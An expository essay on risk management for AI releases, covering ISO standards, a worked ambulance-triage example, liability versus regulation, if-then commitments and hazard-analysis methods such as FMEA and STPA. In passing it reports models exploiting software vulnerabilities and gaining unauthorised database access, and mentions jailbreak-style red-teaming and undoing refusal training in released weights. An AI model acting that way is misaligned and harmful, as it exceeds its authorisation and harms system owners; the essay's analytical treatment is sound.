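# Risk management as a governance practice: identifying threats in advance and making release depend on evidence

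## What is risk management, and what are its steps?

Risk management is the practice of working out what could go wrong with an activity, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and acting to stay within the limit. Factories, hospitals, airlines and banks all do some version of it. For a new product, the work usually leads to a decision about whether to release it, given what its makers know about the harm it could do.

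Risk management developed in several industries. Corporate insurance buyers in the United States named the practice in the mid-twentieth century, when some began asking whether a firm could prevent a loss for less than it cost to insure against it. Chemical companies and other process industries developed methods for searching a plant's design for ways it might fail. Nuclear power and aviation contributed much of the mathematics. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that both industries combine event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial fault, with fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. The US Federal Aviation Administration set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.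 A 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, which Campos and colleagues summarise, found the same five steps in most industries: planning, identification, analysis, treatment and monitoring.

*Risk management* (2018), a short guideline usually called ISO 31000, is a widely used general account of those steps. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, wrote it for any organisation and any kind of risk, which makes it very abstract. A third edition will replace the 2018 text, and the comment period on its committee draft has ended.

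### The vocabulary

In a hypothetical example, a city ambulance service gets more calls at busy hours than it has ambulances. It is considering an AI tool that reads a live transcript of each call and ranks the waiting calls by urgency. About 1,000 of its calls each year are for cardiac arrests.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. One hazard here is that the tool might rank a cardiac arrest low because the caller describes it in words the tool handles badly ("he's gone a funny colour"). ISO's companion vocabulary, *Risk Management* (2022), gives "threat" nearly the same meaning as "hazard", but people in safety work mostly reserve "threat" for intentional harm, such as a caller scripting false emergencies to tie up ambulances.

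Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A frayed cable is the same hazard in a playground as in a locked room, but the risk is much greater in the playground. Likelihood depends on how often people meet the hazard, how often it then leads to a dangerous event, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. For the ambulance service, these are the number of cardiac-arrest calls, the share that the tool ranks too low, and the chance that a dispatcher notices in time.

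A safeguard is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. ISO calls this a "control", and AI developers often call it a "mitigation". Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. ISO notes that it can include unidentified risk, so any figure for residual risk covers only the risks that someone has identified.

### Two definitions of risk, and whose losses count

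ISO 31000 defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. If the ambulance service expects the tool to cut the average wait by one minute, the possibility of a three-minute cut is also a risk. The definition based on likelihood and severity comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

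This difference matters because the objectives in ISO 31000 are the organisation's. Suppose the company that sells the tool runs the process, and its objectives are sales and staying in business. A patient's death in the queue would then enter the analysis as a lawsuit or a lost contract. ISO's list of ways to treat a risk includes sharing it through insurance and taking more of it to pursue an opportunity. A liability policy could bring the company's risk within its own limits without changing the patient's chances. Under Guide 51, the policy would not reduce the risk, because it makes no injury less likely or less severe.

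ISO 31000 takes some account of the public. ISO tells organisations to consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders when they set limits, and it counts anyone affected by a decision as a stakeholder. A company can make public safety one of its objectives, but that is the company's choice, whereas Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society" (while also allowing for cost effectiveness). ISO's wider definition of risk also has an advantage. If the tool goes unused, some callers wait longer than they need to, and an analysis that looks only at harm from the product can easily miss that delay.

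Writers on AI safety have tended to follow Guide 51. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, because it treats protecting life and physical integrity as the main objective. It deliberately leaves out transferring and accepting risk, since neither reduces harm. AI developers' own policies are harder to place. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the international standards and found that such policies often leave the definition of risk implicit. When they do, a reader cannot tell whose losses the developer has weighed.

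### The cycle, step by step

ISO presents the steps in order and adds that in practice organisations go round them repeatedly. Its AI-specific standards build on the same sequence.

#### Scope, context and criteria

The organisation first defines what it is assessing. For the ambulance service, this is the tool as it would run in this control room on this city's calls, including calls at night and calls from people speaking a second language. The organisation then sets risk criteria, the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. According to the ambulance service's records, dispatchers working without the tool delay about two cardiac-arrest calls a year, so the service decides that the tool may delay no more than two a year.

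The service writes this down before anyone tests the tool, because people who choose a limit after seeing the results tend to choose one that the results meet. ISO also says to set criteria at the beginning, but it calls them "dynamic" and tells organisations to amend them where necessary. Amending them is sensible when knowledge changes, but an organisation that has just failed its own test could also do so in order to pass, and the guideline has no rule for telling the two situations apart.

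#### Identification

The next step is to identify what could go wrong. ISO's list of things to consider includes the limits of the organisation's knowledge and the biases of the people involved. The service's staff listen to old recordings, talk to dispatchers, and compile a long list of risks, including the tool ranking a cardiac arrest too low.

#### Analysis

The service now estimates the size of that risk. It runs the tool on recordings of 5,000 past cardiac-arrest calls, and the tool ranks 60 of them (1.2%) too low. The service receives 1,000 such calls a year, so about 12 would be delayed each year, on the pessimistic assumption that no dispatcher ever catches the mistake. Severity is easier to estimate, since a delay of a few minutes can kill a patient.

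The service has recordings from which it can count cases, but someone assessing a harm that has never happened has nothing to count. ISO offers little help with this problem. It acknowledges that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify and suggests using several techniques together.

#### Evaluation

Evaluation means comparing the estimate with the criterion. The estimate of twelve is more than the criterion of two, so the tool fails. An organisation might then look for safeguards, analyse the risk further, reconsider its objectives or, if the result allows, do nothing more. The service looks for a safeguard.

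#### Treatment

ISO/IEC rank safeguards in order of preference. Safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. They use this order because protection that is part of the product will probably keep working, while guards can break or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions.

The ambulance service could add a line to the manual reminding dispatchers that the tool makes mistakes. That is easy to do but would help very little at three in the morning. It could fit an alarm that sounds when a low-ranked call has waited four minutes, which would help until the alarm went off so often that staff muted it. Or it could change the design. Call-takers already start by asking whether the patient is awake and breathing. The service arranges the system so that any answer other than a clear yes sends the call to the top of the queue before the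 tool can rank it too low.

The order allows measures to be combined. ISO/IEC require guards where design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, and they do not allow information to replace design or guards. For general-purpose AI, Bengio and colleagues describe defence-in-depth, in which developers layer several imperfect safeguards so that others still work when one fails.

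Safeguards can also create new risks. Some people who have only fainted will now go to the top of the queue, and a stroke patient may wait longer behind them. The service has to assess that risk too.

The service then repeats the test on 5,000 new recordings from a neighbouring city, because staff designed the safeguard around the first 60 mistakes and it would naturally do well on those. This time 3 calls end up too low, which works out at 0.6 delayed calls a year. Because 3 is a small count, the true figure could be as high as about 1.6 at 95% confidence. Both figures are under two, so the director releases the tool.

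Five misplaced calls would have made the decision harder. The estimate would have been one delayed call a year, well within the limit, but the upper figure would have been about 2.1, and the service did not specify in its criterion which of the two numbers counts.

If no safeguard had worked, the ambulance service would have to keep reducing the risk under Guide 51 until it was tolerable. ISO 31000 is less strict. It lists not starting the activity as an option, but where treatment falls short, its instruction is to record the risk and keep it under review. An organisation could follow ISO 31000 and still release the tool at 12 delayed calls a year. To prevent this, the ambulance service has to add its own release condition, a requirement it must show it has met before the system goes into use.

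#### Monitoring, communication and recording

These run alongside all the other steps. After release, the service checks what place the tool gave the call for every confirmed cardiac arrest, and it stops using the tool if a third call is delayed within twelve months. A first year with no delayed calls would be weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the true rate were two a year, about one year in seven would pass without any. ISO/IEC note that a small number of accidents does not necessarily mean a low risk. If the supplier updates the model, the service goes back to analysis, because its test results come from the old version.

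ISO distinguishes communication (telling people things) from consultation (asking people for their views, which are expected to shape the decision). Dispatchers and patients' groups therefore need to hear about the limit of two while the service can still change it. The written record covers the test results, the assumption that nobody catches a mistake, and the name of the risk owner, ISO's term for the person with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. For a more complicated system, the record might include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

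### Applying the steps to frontier models

The ambulance tool does one job, and the service knew which mistake to test for. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and people use it in ways its developer never planned. Some definitions also include potential danger. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, describe frontier AI as highly capable AI whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

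Developers therefore spend much of their effort on what a model can do. A capability evaluation tests this, especially whether the model can do something dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, gives the examples of advanced cyber threats and helping someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. Assessing the risk also requires separate estimates of how likely anyone is to use the ability and how much damage would follow.

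Red-teaming is a search for weaknesses by people who act as attackers or careless users, for instance by looking for prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Unlike a fixed set of test questions, red-teamers can adapt to the system they are testing. But Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no weaknesses does not show the risk is low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

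Apollo Research (2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Staff may work with a new model for weeks or months before the public can. The ambulance service could treat release as the start of exposure to the hazard, but a frontier developer that applies its conditions only to public release has already been running the model by the time it checks them.

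## Why identify threats before harm occurs and hold back release until there is evidence?

An organisation could instead release a product, watch for harm, compensate the victims and fix the fault. Makers of garden chairs and word games mostly do this, and few people object. The argument for identifying threats and gathering evidence before release depends on several claims about the product and its maker, and it is weak where those claims are false.

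### The argument

Some harms are permanent. An ambulance service can refund a caller it overcharged, but it can do nothing for a patient who died waiting. Trial and error works when the errors are small enough to survive and learn from. Releasing an AI model can also be permanent. Holden Karnofsky notes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model) can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. If a developer publishes the weights and then learns that the model can help someone build a weapon, it cannot recall the copies.

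Developers know more than outsiders about what they have built, and before release hardly anyone else has used it. Frontier AI companies also hold much of the relevant technical expertise, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law. If the developer does not look for a fault, users will probably find it. This is a good reason to make the developer look, but not to believe whatever it reports, since it earns money from the release.

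A product is easiest to control before it spreads. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this point in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. Early on, people can still control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because many effects appear only after people have deployed a technology widely and built social and economic arrangements around it. By the time the ambulance service discovers a fault in its tool, for example, it may have moved half its dispatchers to other jobs.

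Collingridge's dilemma only partly supports acting early, because control is easier then but knowledge is poor. Testing before release is an attempt to get some of the missing knowledge before control becomes difficult, but it reveals only the effects that show up in a test. Collingridge advised favouring choices that people can correct later, an incremental approach that Genus and Stirling review in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A developer can follow that advice by releasing a model in stages, first to a few users and then to more, as long as it keeps the weights private.

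Finally, a rule written beforehand is harder to bend, which is why the ambulance service set its limit before testing. By launch week, the company has announced the date, staff have spent a year on the product, and a rival may have already launched. Those pressures remain under a written rule, but someone has to break or amend it to release without the evidence, and colleagues can see them do it. How much this helps depends on who is watching. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such commitments for AI, does not expect voluntary ones to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

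### Why not sue afterwards?

The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to be careful, without any inspection before release. The economist Steven Shavell explains why in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. Society is best off when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A company that has to pay h after every accident bears exactly that total, so it chooses the right amount of care out of self-interest. If companies always had to pay in this way, release conditions imposed by law would mainly add paperwork.

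*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation before harm occurs works better.

One is knowledge. Where a company understands the risk better than the regulator, liability works better, because the company chooses its own precautions and the regulator might order the wrong ones. This complicates the argument above, since developers' superior knowledge is a reason for them to search for threats but also a reason against detailed government rules on how to make a model safe. It is a much weaker reason against a rule that requires evidence and leaves the method open. For a harm that has never happened, the company may not know p(x) either.

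Liability also deters a company less if the company could not pay for the harm it causes. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". If its assets a are less than the harm h, it minimises x + p(x)a, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident, and so it spends too little on care. A company with 200 million that could cause 2 billion of harm has the same incentives as one whose accidents are a tenth as bad. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect from environmental liability. It also describes compulsory insurance as a remedy, because premiums spread the expected loss over the years before any accident. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to insure against a debt it would never pay. But insurers can charge careful companies less only if they can observe care, so the insurer of a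 frontier model would need much the same evidence as a regulator.

The company might also never be sued. A family whose father died in the ambulance queue may not know that software ranked the call. If only one victim in four sues successfully, the company expects to pay a quarter of the harm it does. Courts could correct for this by quadrupling the damages. Shavell's general rule is that damages for a harm h should be h/q, where q is the chance of being held liable. Raising damages does not help if the company could not have paid even h.

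The last is administrative cost, which is usually lower under liability because nobody has to do anything until harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. Each liability case is expensive, though. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit therefore favour rules set in advance, while private knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, and leave the typical accident mainly to the courts. A chatbot misquoting a refund policy is a typical accident, but a model helping someone start an epidemic is not, because no company could pay for the harm and investigators might never trace it to the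 model. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using both methods together is generally better than using either alone.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski for the view that proactive regulation of AI can prevent harms that litigation could only compensate for.

### If-then commitments

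An if-then commitment sets out when a developer will hold back an AI model. If the model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. The safeguards depend on what the model can do because strict safeguards on every model would be expensive, and most models do not need them. Several AI developers have built their safety policies on this idea.

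Karnofsky gives an example of an if-then commitment for chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model crosses it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance (over 10%, say) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

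The rule is attractive because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the future. Someone who expects the capability next year thinks the commitment will soon require serious work, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the commitment to require only a few tests. The developer also learns from the commitment what its tests are for and roughly when its security has to be ready.

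Nobody can run the ideal test, which would be to ask novices to build a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology, reasoning that a model that fails them could not stand in for an expert. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model could, so Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with safeguards taking effect when tests suggest the threshold is near.

Karnofsky acknowledges several weaknesses in this approach. Testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability. The approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and the threats named in today's commitments may turn out to be the wrong ones. Careful developers can also fall behind careless ones, so Karnofsky suggests an escape clause that would release a developer from its commitment if a rival without one is close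 to building a more capable model. This protects the careful developer, but the commitment may lapse when competition is most intense.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI system shows what looks like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of the conditions, and that companies should pause. These conditions may have been too vague to be good ones, since "what looks like deceptive behaviour" covers a great deal. Nobody wrote such commitments down, so they have had no effect, and vague wording would have left plenty of room for argument even if somebody had.

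### When is a test worth its cost?

Suppose a developer is considering a one-month test that costs 10 million. The test detects 80% of unsafe systems but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Each false alarm costs 20 million in extra work and delay, and releasing an unsafe system costs 2 billion.

If 1% of 1,000 such systems are unsafe, the test catches 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and prevents 16 billion of harm. Testing all 1,000 costs 10 billion, and the 99 false alarms cost about 2 billion, so testing saves about 4 billion overall. If only 0.5% are unsafe, the test catches 4 of the 5 and prevents 8 billion of harm. Testing and false alarms still cost about 12 billion, so testing loses about 4 billion.

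The break-even point lies between the two. If p is the chance that a system is unsafe, the test pays when

0.8 × 2,000p > 10 + 0.1 × 20 × (1 − p)

in millions, which gives p greater than about 0.75%, or one system in 133. The table shows how that figure moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | The test pays if the chance of an unsafe system exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.75% |
| An unsafe release costs 20 billion | 0.075% |
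| An unsafe release costs 200 million | 7.4% |
| The test detects only 40% of unsafe systems | 1.5% |
| The test wrongly flags 50% of safe systems | 1.2% |
| The month's delay costs a further 100 million | 7.0% |

Halving the test's accuracy matters less than one might expect. The size of the harm matters a great deal, so the argument for testing is much stronger for frontier models than for word games. The 200 million row also illustrates Shavell's point about assets. A company with only 200 million to lose finds the test worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 7.4%, while everyone else would want it to test when the chance is above 0.75%. If the true chance is 2%, the company saves money by skipping a test that the public would want it to run.

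All of these figures apply only if the developer holds back the unsafe systems its test catches. If it releases them anyway, even a perfectly accurate test has no benefit.

Critics care most about the delay row. A month's wait costs the company revenue and also deprives the people who would have benefited from the product, but a company's accounts don't include their loss.

### Drugs that arrived late or never

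The best-known evidence on the harm from delaying release comes from medicine. Before 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had up to 180 days to block a new drug if its maker had not shown that it was safe. Then, in Europe, thalidomide caused birth defects when some women took it during pregnancy. Congress responded with amendments that required makers to prove a drug effective as well as safe and removed the FDA's deadline.

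Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not previously on the market) introduced before and after the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To test whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman built a model from pre-1962 data on the size of the drug market, spending on physicians and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year without the amendments, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to them. A comparison with Britain supported this conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

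Peltzman found little evidence in hospital purchases, state lists of approved drugs or the American Medical Association's evaluations that the fall in new drugs after 1962 had spared patients ineffective ones. A deliberately pessimistic estimate put the waste from spending on ineffective drugs at about a third of the benefit from new drugs, roughly the same share before and after 1962. Peltzman remarked that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data. The overall loss to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

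More recent evidence that speed can be valuable comes from *Peltzman Revisited*, which finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Regulators also have a reason to give too little weight to the harm from delay, because patients injured by a bad drug can appear on television, while those who die for lack of a drug that nobody developed usually don't know that one could have saved them.

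This objection is serious, but it doesn't apply to every form of conditional release. Peltzman's paper leaves out the amendments' effects on drug safety, so its estimate of the loss doesn't subtract the benefit of any disasters they prevented. The FDA also already had the power to hold back unsafe drugs, and it kept thalidomide off the US market under the older law. Peltzman measured the loss from adding a broad second condition and removing the deadline. A developer could accept that finding and still make release depend on a narrow safety condition, with a time limit on the review.

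However, the thalidomide case is less reassuring than it sounds. According to the Cato Institute (2024), the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the harm came to light and might well have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that even the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug out because of the strain of rodent used in the animal tests. If they are right, the detection rate for this harm was near zero, and waiting helped only because evidence arrived from Europe in the meantime.

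Rules set in advance can also encourage innovation. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that if society gains more from a new product than its maker does, the fear of lawsuits may keep the maker from developing it. Safety standards can then help if companies that meet them face smaller penalties in court, or none.

### Precaution and speculative threats

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally to the strong precautionary principle, which holds that people should not go ahead with an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. He argues that the principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. Banning the ambulance tool risks the lives of callers who would have reached help sooner, so the principle forbids the ban as well as the tool. People feel that it gives an answer only because they are attending to one set of risks. Sunstein accepts a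 narrower version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The break-even calculation avoids Sunstein's objection by counting losses on both sides, but it requires a probability.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. They point out that insurers can price car insurance from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but an AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Forecasts of it are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster says 0.01% and another says 10%, the first will skip the test under the formula above and the second will run it.

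Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish speculative risks, where nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. In their view, this category includes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results. They think the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

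Their other main objection is that inspecting a model tells you too little. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud, and neither the model nor a tester examining it has the information to distinguish the two. They would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit and recover from harm. This includes better email filters, stronger security for hospitals and power grids, and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including one from a developer with no release conditions.

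In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Rivals can match the best models within months, so restricting a capability delays rivals by a few months at most. They also recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

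Delaying release by a few months can still help if defenders use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluations before deployment are a fairly mild intervention and, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that the US government has done little to build resilience. For now, the choice is partly between a release condition that a developer could adopt this year and a public investment programme in resilience that has hardly started.

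Resilience depends on foresight too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems and defences against identified risks, which someone must first identify. They also argue against worrying about misalignment, partly because organisations will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. This is also a release condition, but the customer applies it instead of the developer. It would work well for the ambulance service, which has good reason to be careful, but not for a terrorist, who wants the dangerous capability and will not wait for proof that it is safe.

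Other critics dispute the comparison with past technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another LessWrong post, argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier inventions, though its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the 2026 essay replies, stresses that new AI capabilities can surprise even the developers. The potential for surprise makes testing before release more necessary, but it also makes testers more likely to look for the wrong thing.

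Some threats are no longer speculative. Singer and colleagues report that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. These incidents do much to justify release conditions for hacking ability, though they do less to settle how likely a misalignment catastrophe is.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers therefore have to act on uneven evidence, a position Singer and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. Collingridge described a similar dilemma, but governments in 1980 could usually expect a technology to change more slowly while they decided how to respond.

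They propose writing early rules that produce evidence. Companies would design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies would check their claims. This fits Shavell's point about knowledge, because the regulator would not have to decide in advance which precautions are right. Later governments would also be better informed if they wanted stricter rules. But disclosure alone does not stop a release. If the first serious harm is permanent, good evidence about the risk will have helped only if someone had the power to act on it and did so in time.

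## How does an organisation find threats that have not yet caused harm?

A release condition covers only the threats its writers thought of. The ambulance service tested its tool on cardiac arrests because staff had already suggested that the tool might mishandle them. If nobody had, the tool could have passed every test and still delayed those patients. Engineers have developed several methods for searching more systematically, mostly for factories, weapons and aircraft, where a team can list the parts of a system and state what each part is for.

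### Borrowing other people's lists

The easiest way to start is with threats that others have already compiled. The AI Risk Repository, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gathers AI risks from published work and sorts them by cause and subject. A team goes through the entries and decides which apply to its own system. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer should drop an entry only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should record the reason in writing.

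Koessler and Schuett, in a review cited by Ziosi and colleagues, warn that a long list of threats can look complete when it is not. Incident databases add real events, but they cannot include a kind of harm that has not yet occurred. Many also rely on voluntary reports and so over-represent events that attracted publicity.

### Searching the design

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from how a process should work. The team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of the process. For the ambulance tool, "no" might lead someone to ask what happens if the transcript stops halfway through a call, and "more" might lead them to ask what happens if forty people ring about the same motorway crash. The team then records the causes, the consequences and any existing safeguards. The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) is a similar but quicker method in which a facilitator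 works through a process asking "what if" questions. Both are harder to apply to a frontier model, because people use it for things nobody designed it to do and it has no normal operation to deviate from.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team starts with each component or step and lists the ways it could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". Many teams use this number to decide what to fix first.

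Multiplying the scores is hard to justify. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the scores are only rankings, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, show how multiplication ranked a severe failure near the bottom of the list at a British cancer hospital. Calling the wrong patient for radiotherapy scored 10 for severity but only 2 on each of the other two scales, so its total of 40 placed it 31st out of 36 failures. Positioning a patient a few millimetres out scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 and came fourth. They preferred to keep the three scores separate and rank by severity first. FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which every part works as it should.

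Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. To build one, a team writes the accident at the top and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it, joining them with "and" or "or". In the ambulance service, a cardiac-arrest patient waits too long if the tool ranks the call too low and the dispatcher does not notice and the alarm fails. The team then looks for the smallest set of events that is enough to cause the accident. If the alarm uses the same transcript as the tool, one garbled transcript could make both fail. An event tree starts with an event, such as the garbled transcript, and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Neither kind of tree helps with an accident or a starting event that nobody has named.

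System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats safety as a control problem. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For a dispatch tool, the diagram would show that the tool orders the queue, dispatchers can override the tool, and managers decide how many dispatchers are on shift. For each of these actions, the team asks when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it or mistime it, and then why that might happen. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists causes that apply when a person is in control, such as late or unclear feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and errors in the instructions.

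Suppose the ambulance tool works well for months, so dispatchers stop checking it. Managers see few overrides and cut a staff position. Hardly anyone is now looking for the tool's mistakes, even though nothing has broken. A team using STPA has a good chance of spotting this problem, which a team listing faulty components would probably miss.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends STPA for frontier models partly because a team can study the system around a model without understanding the model's inner workings, though this is also a limitation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA identifies only some of the hazards in machine-learning systems, and that an extended version covering development and the finer functions of the software finds more but takes longer. The paper proposes the extended version, so its comparison is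 not neutral.

### How much do these methods find?

Controlled comparisons are rare. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training and two hours of work for each task, and recorded the software safety requirements they found.

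| Technique | Share of all requirements found | Share of types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest, but the students using it found about 10% more requirements per minute than those using FMEA. The first column adds up to 100% because the total includes only the requirements the students found. Nobody knew the true total, so all three techniques could have missed the same important requirement. The students were novices, and the figures for each technique come from only three group reports.

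Much of the other evidence for STPA comes from people who work on it. Leveson and colleagues compared it with the standard aviation process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. With STPA, they found hazards that the standard process had left out, especially ones involving software and people. At Google, two engineers using STPA part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. An earlier analysis would probably have prevented those incidents, although causes are easier to find after an incident than before it.

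*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests a more demanding check, which is to compare a team's list with what goes wrong over the life of the system. Shebl and colleagues did something close to this for two hospital teams that had used FMEA to study how staff prescribe and give two antibiotics. The hospitals' incident database already held 22 relevant reports from the previous three years, and the teams had listed the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine reports were about doses that patients never received, the most common kind of incident.

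Gilmore and Rowbottom's team of seven spent about 30 hours on a lung radiotherapy service. The team's list did not cover 13 of the 38 reported incidents. Most of those 13 were delays and problems with appointment times. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite an earlier radiotherapy study by Yang and colleagues, in which the team missed 13 of 33 incidents. Across the three studies, teams missed between 34% and 41% of incidents.

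They missed similar kinds of incident. When people consider how a step could go wrong, they seem to think more readily of someone doing it badly than of nobody doing it. Gilmore and Rowbottom noticed this in their own meeting and think the scoring made it worse, because a delay often has no physical effect to score. The missed incidents were mostly minor, though. None of the 38 harmed a patient, and those that Yang's team missed had low average severity. But staff had reported all of them voluntarily, so the figures would not include serious mistakes that nobody noticed.

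Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tried to estimate how many risks such an analysis leaves unfound. Two matched groups of five staff examined the same London clinic for people taking blood thinners, on the same day. One group listed 61 risks in two hours using SWIFT, and the other listed 72 in six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA. Only about a third of the risks on each list matched those on the other, counting a partial match as half.

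Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If they mark 61 fish, later catch 72 and find that few of those are marked, the lake must hold many more. Potts and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that there were 190 risks in total, so the two groups together had found fewer than 60% of them. Even 190 is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that the searches were independent and that every risk was equally easy to find. In fact, both groups worked from the same diagram, and some risks are obvious to everyone. Both problems increase the overlap and so reduce the estimate.

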